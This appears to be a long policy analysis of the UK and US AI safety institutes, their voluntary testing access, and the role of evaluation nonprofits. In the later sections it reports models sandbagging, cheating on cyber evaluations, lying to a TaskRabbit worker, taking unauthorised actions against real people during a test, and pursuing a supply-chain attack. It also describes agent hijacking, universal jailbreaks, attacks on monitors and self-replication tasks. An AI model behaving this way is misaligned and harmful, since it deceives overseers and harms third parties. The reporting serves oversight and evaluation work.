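| Term | ARC, 2022–23 | UK institute, from 2023 | US institute, August 2024 | US centre, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements | Voluntary promise to the Prime Minister, with details negotiated afterwards | Non-binding memoranda of understanding | Voluntary agreements, including updated memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic |
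| Model version | Several early versions of GPT-4, but not the final one; not stated for Claude | Some models before release; the companies refused to give weights | Major new models, before and after release | Models before and after release |
| Safeguards removed | Probably few safeguards on some early versions of GPT-4 | Yes, for some later OpenAI models | Not stated | Often reduced or removed |
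| Time allowed | Not stated, but about seven months at most for GPT-4 | Not stated; companies asked for clarity in 2024 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Right to publish | None without the company's consent | Publishes some results and withholds many | Not stated, though it published joint reports that year | Not stated |
| Power to delay release | None | None | None announced | None announced |
| Classified testing | No sign of any | No classified information entered into models on company computers | Not stated | Allowed |

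The governments got better terms than ARC in several respects, and did not need a nonprofit's approval to get them. The US centre can test in classified environments, which matters most for questions about weapons, since a realistic question may itself be secret. The UK institute has published results that ARC would have had to keep confidential. Both have received models without the usual safeguards.

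They did no better at securing the power to delay a release. A government might gain that power through legislation, but a nonprofit's contract with a company would not give the nonprofit comparable authority over that company's other customers or competitors. The time allowed for testing also matters, and it is almost undocumented. A tester who gets a model a few days before launch may find a flaw too late for even a willing developer to fix.

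### Whether governments took over ARC's access

A government could have gained access like ARC's by inheriting its agreement, copying the agreement's form, or bargaining with the companies directly. "Took over" best describes inheriting the agreement, the only one of the three for which there is no evidence. ARC's non-disclosure agreements covered particular pilots, and METR had no formal access commitment to pass on. METR also kept dealing with the companies itself. Like the institutes, it tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, using an earlier version than the one OpenAI released.

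The evidence that the British government copied ARC's arrangements is weak. GPT-4's system card was public by the time Sunak met the company heads, so his officials could have read that OpenAI had let ARC test the model early. ARC's example may have made the government's request seem reasonable, and harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to refuse. But OpenAI had given dozens of outside experts access to GPT-4, so ARC was only one participant in a practice OpenAI had organised. Google DeepMind also joined the British deal, although ARC had not reported testing any of its models.

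The terms don't look copied either. ARC had a duty of secrecy to the companies, whereas the British government worried that the companies would spy on its tests and negotiated a ban on logs. It first asked for the model weights, far more than ARC had received from OpenAI. The American memoranda resemble METR's idea of a formal commitment more than they resemble ARC's arrangements. But early access to new models is such an obvious thing to want that two organisations could easily have thought of it independently.

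Britain's direct bargaining with the companies is well documented. Sunak asked the company heads for access in person, and his officials argued over the details for weeks and gave up their largest demand to protect the relationship. The evidence for the United States is less detailed. The government made agreements with the companies, and the Trump administration renegotiated them to suit its own policies. Bloomberg Government's account of the political setting is also consistent with a bargain in which companies offered access partly to reduce the pressure for regulation.

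ARC showed that a company could let outsiders test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before release, and that restricted access would make the results hard to interpret. The governments then used influence that ARC lacked to get access of their own, so they did not take over ARC's arrangements. The evidence that they built on the nonprofits' work is much weaker here than it is for METR's tasks, which the UK institute demonstrably used.

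### What voluntary access has changed

A sceptic can object that who obtained the access hardly matters if a company can withdraw it, limit it or ignore the results. TIME suggested that the UK institute could be seen as a taxpayer-funded helper to companies worth billions. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, acknowledged that it is hard to avoid depending on good relations with developers under a voluntary system. The retreat over weights shows that this dependence can affect what a government is willing to ask for.

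The best evidence against the sceptic comes from tests of OpenAI's later products. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the US centre found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the agent during a session and impersonated the user. The centre's attack combined ordinary software flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

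The UK institute tested the safeguards in more depth, repeatedly attacking the protections against biological misuse on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave it versions of the models that would comply with harmful requests, along with the written reasoning of the system that monitors the models for danger. Burges Salmon reports that the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforces its rules, and how it trains the classifiers that detect forbidden content.

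These cases show that voluntary access can improve a safeguard. They also suggest that deeper access helps, because a tester who can read the monitor's reasoning is much more likely to see why an attack got through. METR did not claim any such effect for ARC's pilots, which had no formal role in the companies' release decisions. On this measure, the governments have gained more from their access than ARC did.

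But OpenAI had good commercial reasons to make all these fixes. Customers don't want strangers controlling their sessions, and a company that repairs a flaw in a day loses little. A harder test of a voluntary system would be a finding that the developer could address only by delaying a valuable product for months or withdrawing it. No such case appears in these accounts. Mythos comes closest, but Anthropic had decided before the UK institute gave its verdict that the model was too dangerous to release.

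The public record is also a biased sample. The UK institute often keeps both its findings and the companies' responses private, citing security and intellectual property. Some of the unpublished cases may be more impressive than the fixes to ChatGPT Agent, since a government has the most reason to hide the most dangerous flaws. In others, the institute may have told a company about a problem and the company released the model anyway, which neither side would want to publicize.

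## Would the institutes have been built the same way without the nonprofits?

By late 2024 the UK institute was running METR's tasks, but both governments had negotiated their own access to models and hired most of the institutes' leaders from elsewhere. It is unclear how different the institutes would have been without ARC Evals and similar groups. The people involved disagree, and most have an interest in the answer they give.

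### The case that the nonprofits mattered

The clearest official statement in the nonprofits' favour came from the Frontier AI Taskforce, which said that leading on AI safety did not mean starting from scratch and that it was "building on and supporting" other organisations' work. The Taskforce had eight weeks left before the Bletchley summit, so a partner that had already tested two frontier models could save it time.

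*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes a similar sequence. Safety evaluations began to grow quickly inside companies and a few nonprofits in late 2022 and early 2023, but independent evaluators alone could not keep up with the industry. Governments then used these researchers' expertise through partnerships and put more pressure on companies to give access. However, the paper cites METR's and Apollo Research's reviews of their own work as evidence for the nonprofits' early role, and it leaves aside why the institutes emerged.

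Donors make fairly narrow claims about their influence on the institutes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to other philanthropists, lists grants that the funder considers successes. Some of these helped pay for Cybench and LAB-Bench, which were among the outside tests that the US institute used. The appeal also says that the UK institute now uses Redwood Research's approach to controlling untrustworthy AI systems, and that the institute's staff have taken courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Coefficient Giving funds.

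METR is not on the list, and Coefficient Giving does not claim there that it brought about either institute. An organisation appealing for money would have good reason to make that claim if it believed it. But Coefficient Giving might have left it out because critics were already accusing it of steering governments.

Open Philanthropy's stated aims were broad. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that after entering the field in 2015 it concentrated on academic research, policy institutions and training people. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* mentions grants for advising and training governments. Donors who fund such work hope that governments will act sensibly when they need to, which is a much less specific plan than designing an institute.

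ARC Evals does not seem to have called its work a prototype for a government body. It came closest in an early 2023 talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, in which its leader, Barnes, proposed writing a very good set of standards before governments became heavily involved, getting some friendly companies to sign up, and then asking governments to make the standards mandatory. She thought this could work because people are happy to use someone else's work if it saves them from doing their own.

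Barnes wanted governments to enforce standards that others had already written. The institutes instead run tests themselves and cannot make a company comply with anything. ARC Evals was also considering whether to certify companies that followed voluntary standards, but it was not yet a finished organisation that a government could copy. At the time, it described its work as "early-stage and experimental" and said it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative.

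### Other explanations

ChatGPT gave governments a reason to act on AI, and Britain's first response was largely about competitiveness. The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Tech Monitor reported that the taskforce's first priority would be a mission "focused on advancing the UK's AI capability". Joseph, a member of the UK AI Council, wanted national investment in large language models because he feared Britain would lose out to big technology companies and possibly China.

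When the government announced £100 million for the taskforce in April 2023, it planned to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services. The first pilots were due within six months, according to insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023). The announcement also said that Britain should set an example on AI safety, so safety was one of the taskforce's aims from early on.

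A few well-connected people could turn this into a testing organisation. Matt Clifford, an investor who later helped prepare the summit, helped design the taskforce in spring 2023, according to TIME. He was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies when governments had no established way to communicate with OpenAI or Anthropic. Henry de Zoete, the Prime Minister's AI adviser, led work to set up the institute and the summit, according to the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*. He is now the institute's director.

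The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Hogarth was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the government. He could have learned about tests for dangerous abilities from the company itself. None of Hogarth, Clifford or de Zoete came to the work from an evaluation nonprofit.

Britain also had a precedent within government for this kind of organisation. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* says that officials based the new body on the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce. The earlier taskforce was an example of how to set up a specialist team quickly, although it offered no guidance on testing language models.

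The developers had some of that knowledge. OpenAI had organised the testing of GPT-4, and ARC was one of many participants. In May 2023, a group led by a team at DeepMind published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane and others), which proposed testing models for dangerous abilities. It noted that AI researchers already relied heavily on tests for problems such as bias and toxicity. It argued that developers and regulators also needed to be able to identify whether future models could carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people or give instructions for terrorism. Jade Leung, who co-wrote the paper, joined the Taskforce that October. But the paper came out two months after ARC reported on GPT-4 and Claude, so it does not show that the companies had the idea first.

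Security agencies had their own reasons to want tests, and three national security officials sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. In their account of the UK institute's first year, Ilott and Leung quoted a warning from the UK's cyber agency that AI would almost certainly lead to more cyberattacks, but they did not name any nonprofit evaluator. TIME reported that a national security memorandum of October 2024 gave the US institute the job of testing new frontier models and working with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations.

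The US institute could also draw on NIST's long experience of measurement. NIST already had a framework for managing AI risks, and the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* compared OpenAI's work on GPT-4 with that framework. According to Araujo and colleagues, NIST also had a programme outside the institute that planned to evaluate models. Staff at an institute inside NIST would have had many colleagues who understood measurement, but probably few who had tested whether a language model could carry out a task such as renting a server.

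University researchers had meanwhile published the basic agent design that ARC Evals and the institutes both used, and the UK's first research director came from a university. Together, these explanations account well for the creation of some kind of government AI body, but less well for Britain's decision to spend so much of its effort testing models for danger when it had first announced plans for infrastructure and procurement.

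### Comparing the dates

Britain first announced the taskforce in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and defence policy. *How Refreshing?*, an assessment by the defence think tank RUSI, dates the review to 13 March 2023. Britain announced the £100 million on 24 April, according to *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

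| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | Britain announces the taskforce |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and describes ARC's tests in the system card |
| 17 March | ARC's team reports on its tests of GPT-4 and Claude |
| 24 April | Britain announces £100 million for the taskforce |
| May | Sunak asks the heads of three AI companies for early access to models |
| June | Hogarth becomes the taskforce's chair |
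| 7 September | The taskforce announces its partnership with ARC Evals |
| November | Britain and the United States found their institutes |

The taskforce therefore came one day before OpenAI's public account of ARC's tests and four days before ARC's own. Those tests cannot have influenced the decision to create it unless officials had heard about them privately. They could have influenced the funding decision six weeks later, but its stated purposes don't suggest that they did. Akin Gump's summary describes a plan to develop British models to rival ChatGPT and mentions health care and education as areas that would benefit. The partnership with ARC Evals came more than four months after the funding, so it cannot explain that decision.

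The nonprofits had more opportunity to influence what the taskforce did next. Between April and September, its main purpose changed from building up British AI to testing the most advanced models for dangers. ARC's results and OpenAI's story of GPT-4 lying to a TaskRabbit worker were public throughout this period, and a minister could understand the story without technical knowledge.

But officials were hearing about the dangers from other people too. According to TIME, Sunak asked the company heads in May why they had signed a declaration that compared the risks of AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war. This was almost certainly the statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a donor-funded nonprofit. The center published it about a week after the meeting, so either Sunak had seen it early or TIME's sources combined two conversations. If TIME is right, a nonprofit's advocacy had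 a more visible effect on the Prime Minister than ARC's tests. The statement probably influenced him so much because the heads of the companies had signed it.

When Hogarth was appointed in June, Sunak gave him the job of building British leadership in "AI safety and development", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. By September, the Taskforce's progress report was almost entirely about risk. The focus shifted gradually over a busy few months, and the order of events is not enough to separate ARC's influence from that of Hogarth, Clifford or the company heads. The public dates also don't show what officials discussed with Christiano before he joined the advisory board.

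### Comparing the subjects of the tests

If the nonprofits shaped the institutes' tests, their influence should be clearest in autonomy, where they had done the most work, and weaker in subjects where others had more experience. Barnes said in 2023 that her team's tests did not cover biological weapons or models that influence large numbers of people through conversation, because others were working on these dangers and her team lacked the capacity to do more on them.

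| Subject | Main outside experience in 2023 | The institutes' early work |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | ARC Evals | Among the UK's first published results; the UK later used METR's tasks |
| Cyber | Security agencies, security firms and competitions | Both institutes tested it, mostly with security challenges |
| Biology and chemistry | Government specialists, RAND and scientific researchers | Among the UK's first published results; the US published biology results in 2024 |
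| Effects on society | Universities, companies and the Collective Intelligence Project | The UK worked on it, but its first published results did not cover it |

The UK institute's first published results came from tests in April 2024 on models that were already public. The tests covered cyber abilities, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. Autonomy was therefore an early priority, but only one of four subjects. This is roughly what one would expect if ARC Evals had influenced one part of the programme and the institute had built the rest with other people's help.

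By February 2024 the institute had 22 partner organisations and two dozen researchers, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). ARC Evals, Redwood and the Center for AI Safety could be at most three of those partners.

One problem with the comparison is that governments have secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks but had no comparable expertise in self-replicating AI in 2023, so they would have needed outside help with autonomy whether or not ARC Evals was especially good at it. Another is that safety donors paid for work in several of these subjects. Stanford researchers made Cybench, which suggests that the US institute did not need METR for its cyber tests, but this doesn't show that the institute would have had the same tests without Open Philanthropy.

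### Comparing the two countries

Both governments could get help from the same nonprofits. METR is a partner of the UK institute and belongs to a consortium that NIST set up around the US one. Christiano advised the British government before working for the American one. If access to nonprofit expertise had determined what the institutes became, they should have been much more alike.

Araujo and colleagues found that by October 2024 only the UK institute had published substantial work on evaluations. The US institute had about a dozen staff and roughly a tenth of the UK institute's budget. It had the most detailed plans of the three institutes they compared in depth, and it had drafted guidelines for managing the risk of people misusing powerful models. Soon afterwards, it published joint test results with the UK institute.

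Much of this difference reflects where each government put its institute and how much political support the institute received. Britain built its institute close to the Prime Minister, whereas the US government put its own inside a standards agency. TIME described the American offices as "moldy". The US institute chose a company, Scale AI, as its first authorised third-party evaluator, as reported in FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

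The richer institute made more visible use of METR's work, although the poorer one needed free help more. This is probably because an institute still needs engineers to adapt another group's tasks, run them on each new model and work out why a run failed. A government with a large technical team can therefore benefit more from a nonprofit than one that struggles to staff its own office.

Japan set up an institute in February 2024 under an agency of its economy ministry. It said the institute would not do research and development, and planned to use tests from other countries' institutes instead. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre. These examples suggest that once Britain and the United States had institutes, another government could create one for diplomatic and administrative reasons without first assembling a team of experienced evaluators.

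But the British, US and Japanese institutes are not independent cases. Araujo and colleagues say the British process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced all three. If ARC Evals changed what Britain did, it could also have influenced the other two institutes through the British government. The comparison is good evidence that access to the nonprofits was not enough to produce a strong testing institute, but it can't show whether Britain could have built one as quickly without them.

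### What the nonprofits probably changed

The British taskforce would almost certainly have existed without the evaluation groups, because the government announced it before ARC's results became public. It would probably also have become a testing institute by November 2023. A reasonable estimate is about 80%, since Sunak, Clifford, Hogarth, the planned summit and the companies' own warnings would still have been there. The main reason for doubt is that a national language model had influential supporters that spring, and ARC had given the government a working example of outsiders testing someone else's model. The chance would be lower without any safety philanthropy, because that would also remove the Center for AI Safety's statement and some donor-funded training and research.

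ARC Evals probably mattered even less to whether the US institute was created, because NIST could house it and the British plans gave the US government a reason to announce something at the same time. The US institute might still have been a different kind of body if Britain had chosen to build a language model instead.

The evaluation groups probably had little effect on when either institute started. The November summit gave both governments an obvious occasion to announce an institute, and the British team had been working since June. Without ARC Evals, that team would have had less to show at the summit, but ministers could still have launched an institute before its tests were ready.

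The nonprofits probably had more effect on what the UK institute tested first. ARC's team took about six months to go from advertising for staff to reporting on GPT-4 and Claude, and a government team starting without that experience might have needed about as long. More money and published agent designs could have shortened this, while negotiations over access could have lengthened it. Without the nonprofits, autonomy testing could plausibly have started three to nine months later, with little or no delay for cyber and biology.

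METR's contribution is easiest to see in the quality of the tests. Without METR's long tasks, the UK institute would have had to pay people to write replacements and time how long they take, or judge a model's ability to work alone mainly from shorter tasks. The US institute's published tests would probably have been the same without them.

The 80% estimate is the most likely to be wrong. The Taskforce's internal papers from April to September 2023 could show who argued for testing rather than a national model, and what evidence they used. If officials changed course because they read about ARC's tests of GPT-4, the nonprofits would deserve credit for far more than a few months' head start on autonomy testing.

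## What the UK and US institutes can do on their own in 2026

In 2024 the UK institute relied on METR for its longest tasks. It has since written its own tests for many of the dangers it studies, and now depends much more on cooperation from developers than from any nonprofit. The US centre also runs its own tests, but in 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing. That year the president also assigned an intelligence agency to decide which models need early government scrutiny.

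### The UK institute's staff and findings

The UK AI Security Institute took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024. Its technical team had more than 30 people by May 2024 and now has more than 100. According to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), the institute had tested 16 models by January 2025 and more than 30 by December, roughly doubling its total that year.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combines two years of these results. It covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. For most tests, the institute ran each task ten times on each model.

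| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Under 9% success in late 2023 | About 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below experts in 2022 | About 60% above experts in 2025 |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025 |
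| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a different model released six months later |

The biology result is relative to a low expert score. The institute uses private sets of more than 280 deliberately hard questions each for biology and chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored only 38% in biology, so a model 60% above them would score about 61%. Models did better at explaining why an experiment had gone wrong, with the best scoring almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%, or a little over 80%.

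The institute also tested whether this knowledge helps people. Non-experts who used a frontier model to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group that had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that odds ratio would mean about 54% of the model group did. The study was about written plans, and a novice could still fail to carry out a good plan in a laboratory.

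The self-replication tasks matter most for judging how much the UK institute relied on the nonprofits, because autonomy was the subject on which it had most needed outside help. The tasks come from RepliBench, which the institute built itself, and include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. ARC Evals had designed its 2023 pilot around the same danger, but RepliBench also tests whether a model could obtain its own weights, which ARC's definition did not require.

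Models are much better at the early stages of self-replication, getting money and computing power, than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. The institute thinks current models are unlikely to complete all the stages in the real world, and it has not seen one try spontaneously.

The UK institute found a universal jailbreak, a method of attack that works for many different harmful requests, in every system it tested. The best safeguards now take far longer to break, but mainly for biological misuse, and other systems released at about the same time could be broken with simple, widely known methods. More capable models were hardly any harder to attack, with differences in capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. Companies therefore have to spend money and effort on safeguards specifically.

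All these results assume the model performs as well as it can. A model could look safer than it is by deliberately underperforming in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can do this when told to, and the institute's methods for catching them worked less well on a larger model doing a complicated task. The institute had not caught any model sandbagging unprompted.

The report is hard for outsiders to check because it describes trends instead of comparing named models, and the institute keeps the details of its most dangerous tests secret. There are good reasons for both choices, but they mean readers have to trust the institute more than they have to trust METR, which publishes a time horizon for each model by name.

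### Cyber tests in 2026

The institute has published more in 2026 about the cyber abilities of AI models than about any other risk. In 2025 it tested the first model to complete an expert-level cyber task, the kind that usually requires a person to have more than ten years of experience. The length of the cyber tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person, rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months.

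For this measure, the UK AI Security Institute asked experts to estimate how long its tasks would take a person, instead of timing people as METR did. Estimates are cheaper, but any error in them carries into the result. In May 2026 the institute reported that the doubling time had shortened and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trend.

The institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks that a model has to attack step by step. One of them has nine stages. In the 2025 report, models were getting better at the easiest of the first three ranges but rarely completed the other two. In early 2026 the institute ran seven models on two ranges it had built itself. That spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did significantly better than earlier models on multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated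 attacks from start to finish. The institute may soon face METR's problem of running out of tests that are hard enough.

A model's score also depends on how much the tester spends. The institute's staff raised one leading model's score on a set of practice tasks by nearly ten percentage points after working for two weeks on the program that connects the model to its tools. To reach a 25% success rate, their best program needed about 13% of the tokens that a basic one did. The institute and Irregular, a security company, also found that recent models succeed more often when they can use more tokens. Raising the token limit also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. A tester with little money could therefore unintentionally report that a model is weaker than it is.

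In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A test that checks only the final answer can miss this. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher about to join the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example of a tester who checks only that an AI agent booked the right flight and so misses a serious mistake it made along the way. The institute has released software that helps evaluators read the full record of what an agent did.

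The tests can be dangerous too. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. The institute disclosed this and later examined why one of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services that other people rely on). On 1 October, the institute described new security measures for its tests and acknowledged that it had more to do.

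In September the UK AI Security Institute also reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### The UK institute's partners and legal powers

The UK institute built Inspect, RepliBench and its new cyber ranges itself. One of its teams attacks the systems AI companies use to monitor their own models, much as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. The institute works with outsiders mostly when they have something it lacks.

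The companies have the models and the details of their safeguards. Beaumont reports that the UK institute's biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic exposed dozens of vulnerabilities. A competition with Gray Swan, in which many people attacked AI agents, found 62,000 more. The institute shares work on cyber defence with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and pays outside researchers to study problems it can't cover alone. By February 2026 its Alignment Project had £27 million and was funding 60 projects.

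In its summaries of the 2026 cyber tests, the institute names Irregular and the US centre as partners, but none of the donor-funded evaluators. This fits the earlier evidence that its cyber work owed more to the security field than to METR. It still uses METR's time horizon, a published method that it can apply without METR's help.

The institute has no known legal power to require developers to hand over a model. It had no statutory powers at the start of 2025, and that September it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". Beaumont, then its director, wrote that developers continued to work with it because its evaluations were rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real risks, which suggests that the law did not oblige them to. The government also has memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute, and in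 late 2025 the institute agreed a research partnership with Google DeepMind. But these agreements are much weaker than a law that applied to every developer, including unwilling ones.

### The US centre's tests

The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but it may not have tested more models than the UK institute, because a tester can evaluate the same model before and after release.

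The centre makes up for its small size by using other agencies' experts. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* explains that these experts regularly comment on its tests through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the centre convenes. The centre spends about $10 million a year, too little to employ specialists in every kind of weapon, but it can ask the departments that already employ them.

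Classified testing also lets the centre's evaluators compare a model's answers with what the government knows about real weapons or attacks. A nonprofit might employ a few people with security clearances, but it would need the government's permission to use classified material.

### The centre's new mission and lost directors

The administration changed the centre's purpose in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it. His announcement made it industry's main point of contact in the government and gave it the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments (Oduro, 2025, *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*). The original institute had aimed to advance the science of AI safety with academics and civil society. Even then, Oduro, who works at the research group Data & Society, had found it hard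 to get bias and discrimination onto the agenda.

Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* adds that the centre was to look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium NIST had set up alongside the institute had grown to about 280 members, and that NIST dropped "safety" from its name too in 2026. But Tom's Hardware judged that the centre's main work, testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, had stayed largely the same. The change of mission seems to have affected whom the centre served more than what it measured.

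CAISI's leadership trouble began in April 2026, when the administration pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic, a company it was in a dispute with.

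A director who has recently left a company might still favour it out of loyalty, even after giving up their shares. But most people who know how to test frontier models learned at a few companies. A government that rules out those companies' former employees has to recruit from universities, other agencies and nonprofits such as METR, which together have far fewer experienced candidates.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head. A department official said that Fall's appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), which makes his departure look less like a crisis. But although Raman was already considering candidates for the permanent post in July, the Associated Press reported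 on 8 November that it was still empty.

### The end of public reports

In June 2026, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out an executive order on AI security that Trump had signed about a week earlier. The account comes from unnamed people in a Wall Street Journal story, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Officials also told the centre to remove its May announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre continued to test models and work with other agencies internally.

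The centre had still not resumed publication in November, five months later. Congress had begun asking for an explanation in August, and by then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, even though the centre had found flaws in OpenAI's products. But OpenAI had reason to prefer a familiar civilian partner to security officials who might want to slow down a release.

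One of the centre's results did become public in July, when the UK AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that the two bodies had carried out together. They found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability. The White House had little reason to object to that conclusion, so this exception does not show that the centre could have published something embarrassing to an American company.

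When the centre stopped publishing, outside researchers lost its scores and the details of its tests. The 2024 reports had listed the tasks and described how the institutes ran them, so others could notice mistakes and reuse the methods. Officials and the developer can still learn from an unpublished test, but researchers at METR or a university can't, and voters can't tell whether anyone acted on a warning.

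### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, led to this pause. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main testing work to the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. These departments must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, but the order does not name the US centre.

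The departments had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, officials in the Department of War. The NSA director is not required to consult NIST at this stage.

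They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

If a developer plans to give a covered model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 March 2027, government testers could have it from 30 January under the framework. The developer could also give them only a week, or not take part, without breaking the order. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Thirty days is enough to run many prepared tests, but the UK institute spent two weeks just improving the program for one model, so a month could leave little time to fix any problems the testers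 find.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies several ways the system could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The order also relies on existing budgets and does not make clear what resources the agencies will have to build the benchmark.

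Secrecy helps because an attacker could use a public benchmark to learn which methods the government can and can't detect, and a developer could train a model to pass it. But Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. Researchers and journalists will not know where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently.

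The NSA also plays a large part in setting the threshold and then makes the final decision about each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process could catch its errors. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, a term that still had no public definition in October, two months after the framework was due.

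These research centres already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances and contracts with the Defense Department, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. METR does not depend on AI companies for money either, but it lacks the other three advantages. If Congress or the administration took up the proposal, the US would have an outside check on its cyber tests without relying on a donor-funded nonprofit.

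### Is American testing moving away from the centre?

Before June, the US centre was the main government body that tested unreleased models and published results. The NSA now decides which models are covered because of their cyber abilities, and the White House has a say in what the centre publishes. A national security memorandum of 5 June also told several departments and the NSA's AI Security Center to work with industry on the security of advanced AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that the memorandum's section on AI threats left out the US centre.

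The centre's managers may be moving as well. On 12 October CNA, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. The Associated Press later reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither report describes a formal transfer of the whole centre.

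There is less evidence that the centre has lost the ability to run tests. It kept working after its public reports stopped, and in October it still had a role in the administration's plan for testing models before release. Some officials complained in June that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. If they were right, the government may be duplicating the work instead of moving it. The NSA also has its own cyber expertise, and had already helped judge the US cyber tests of OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

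The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. The order does not assign anyone to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon or act outside human control, so that testing remains with the centre by default. A centre with no permanent director and fewer senior staff could do it badly, even if the NSA tests cyber abilities very well.

Critics fear that the centre's closeness to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, according to the Associated Press. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy on powerful AI systems. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

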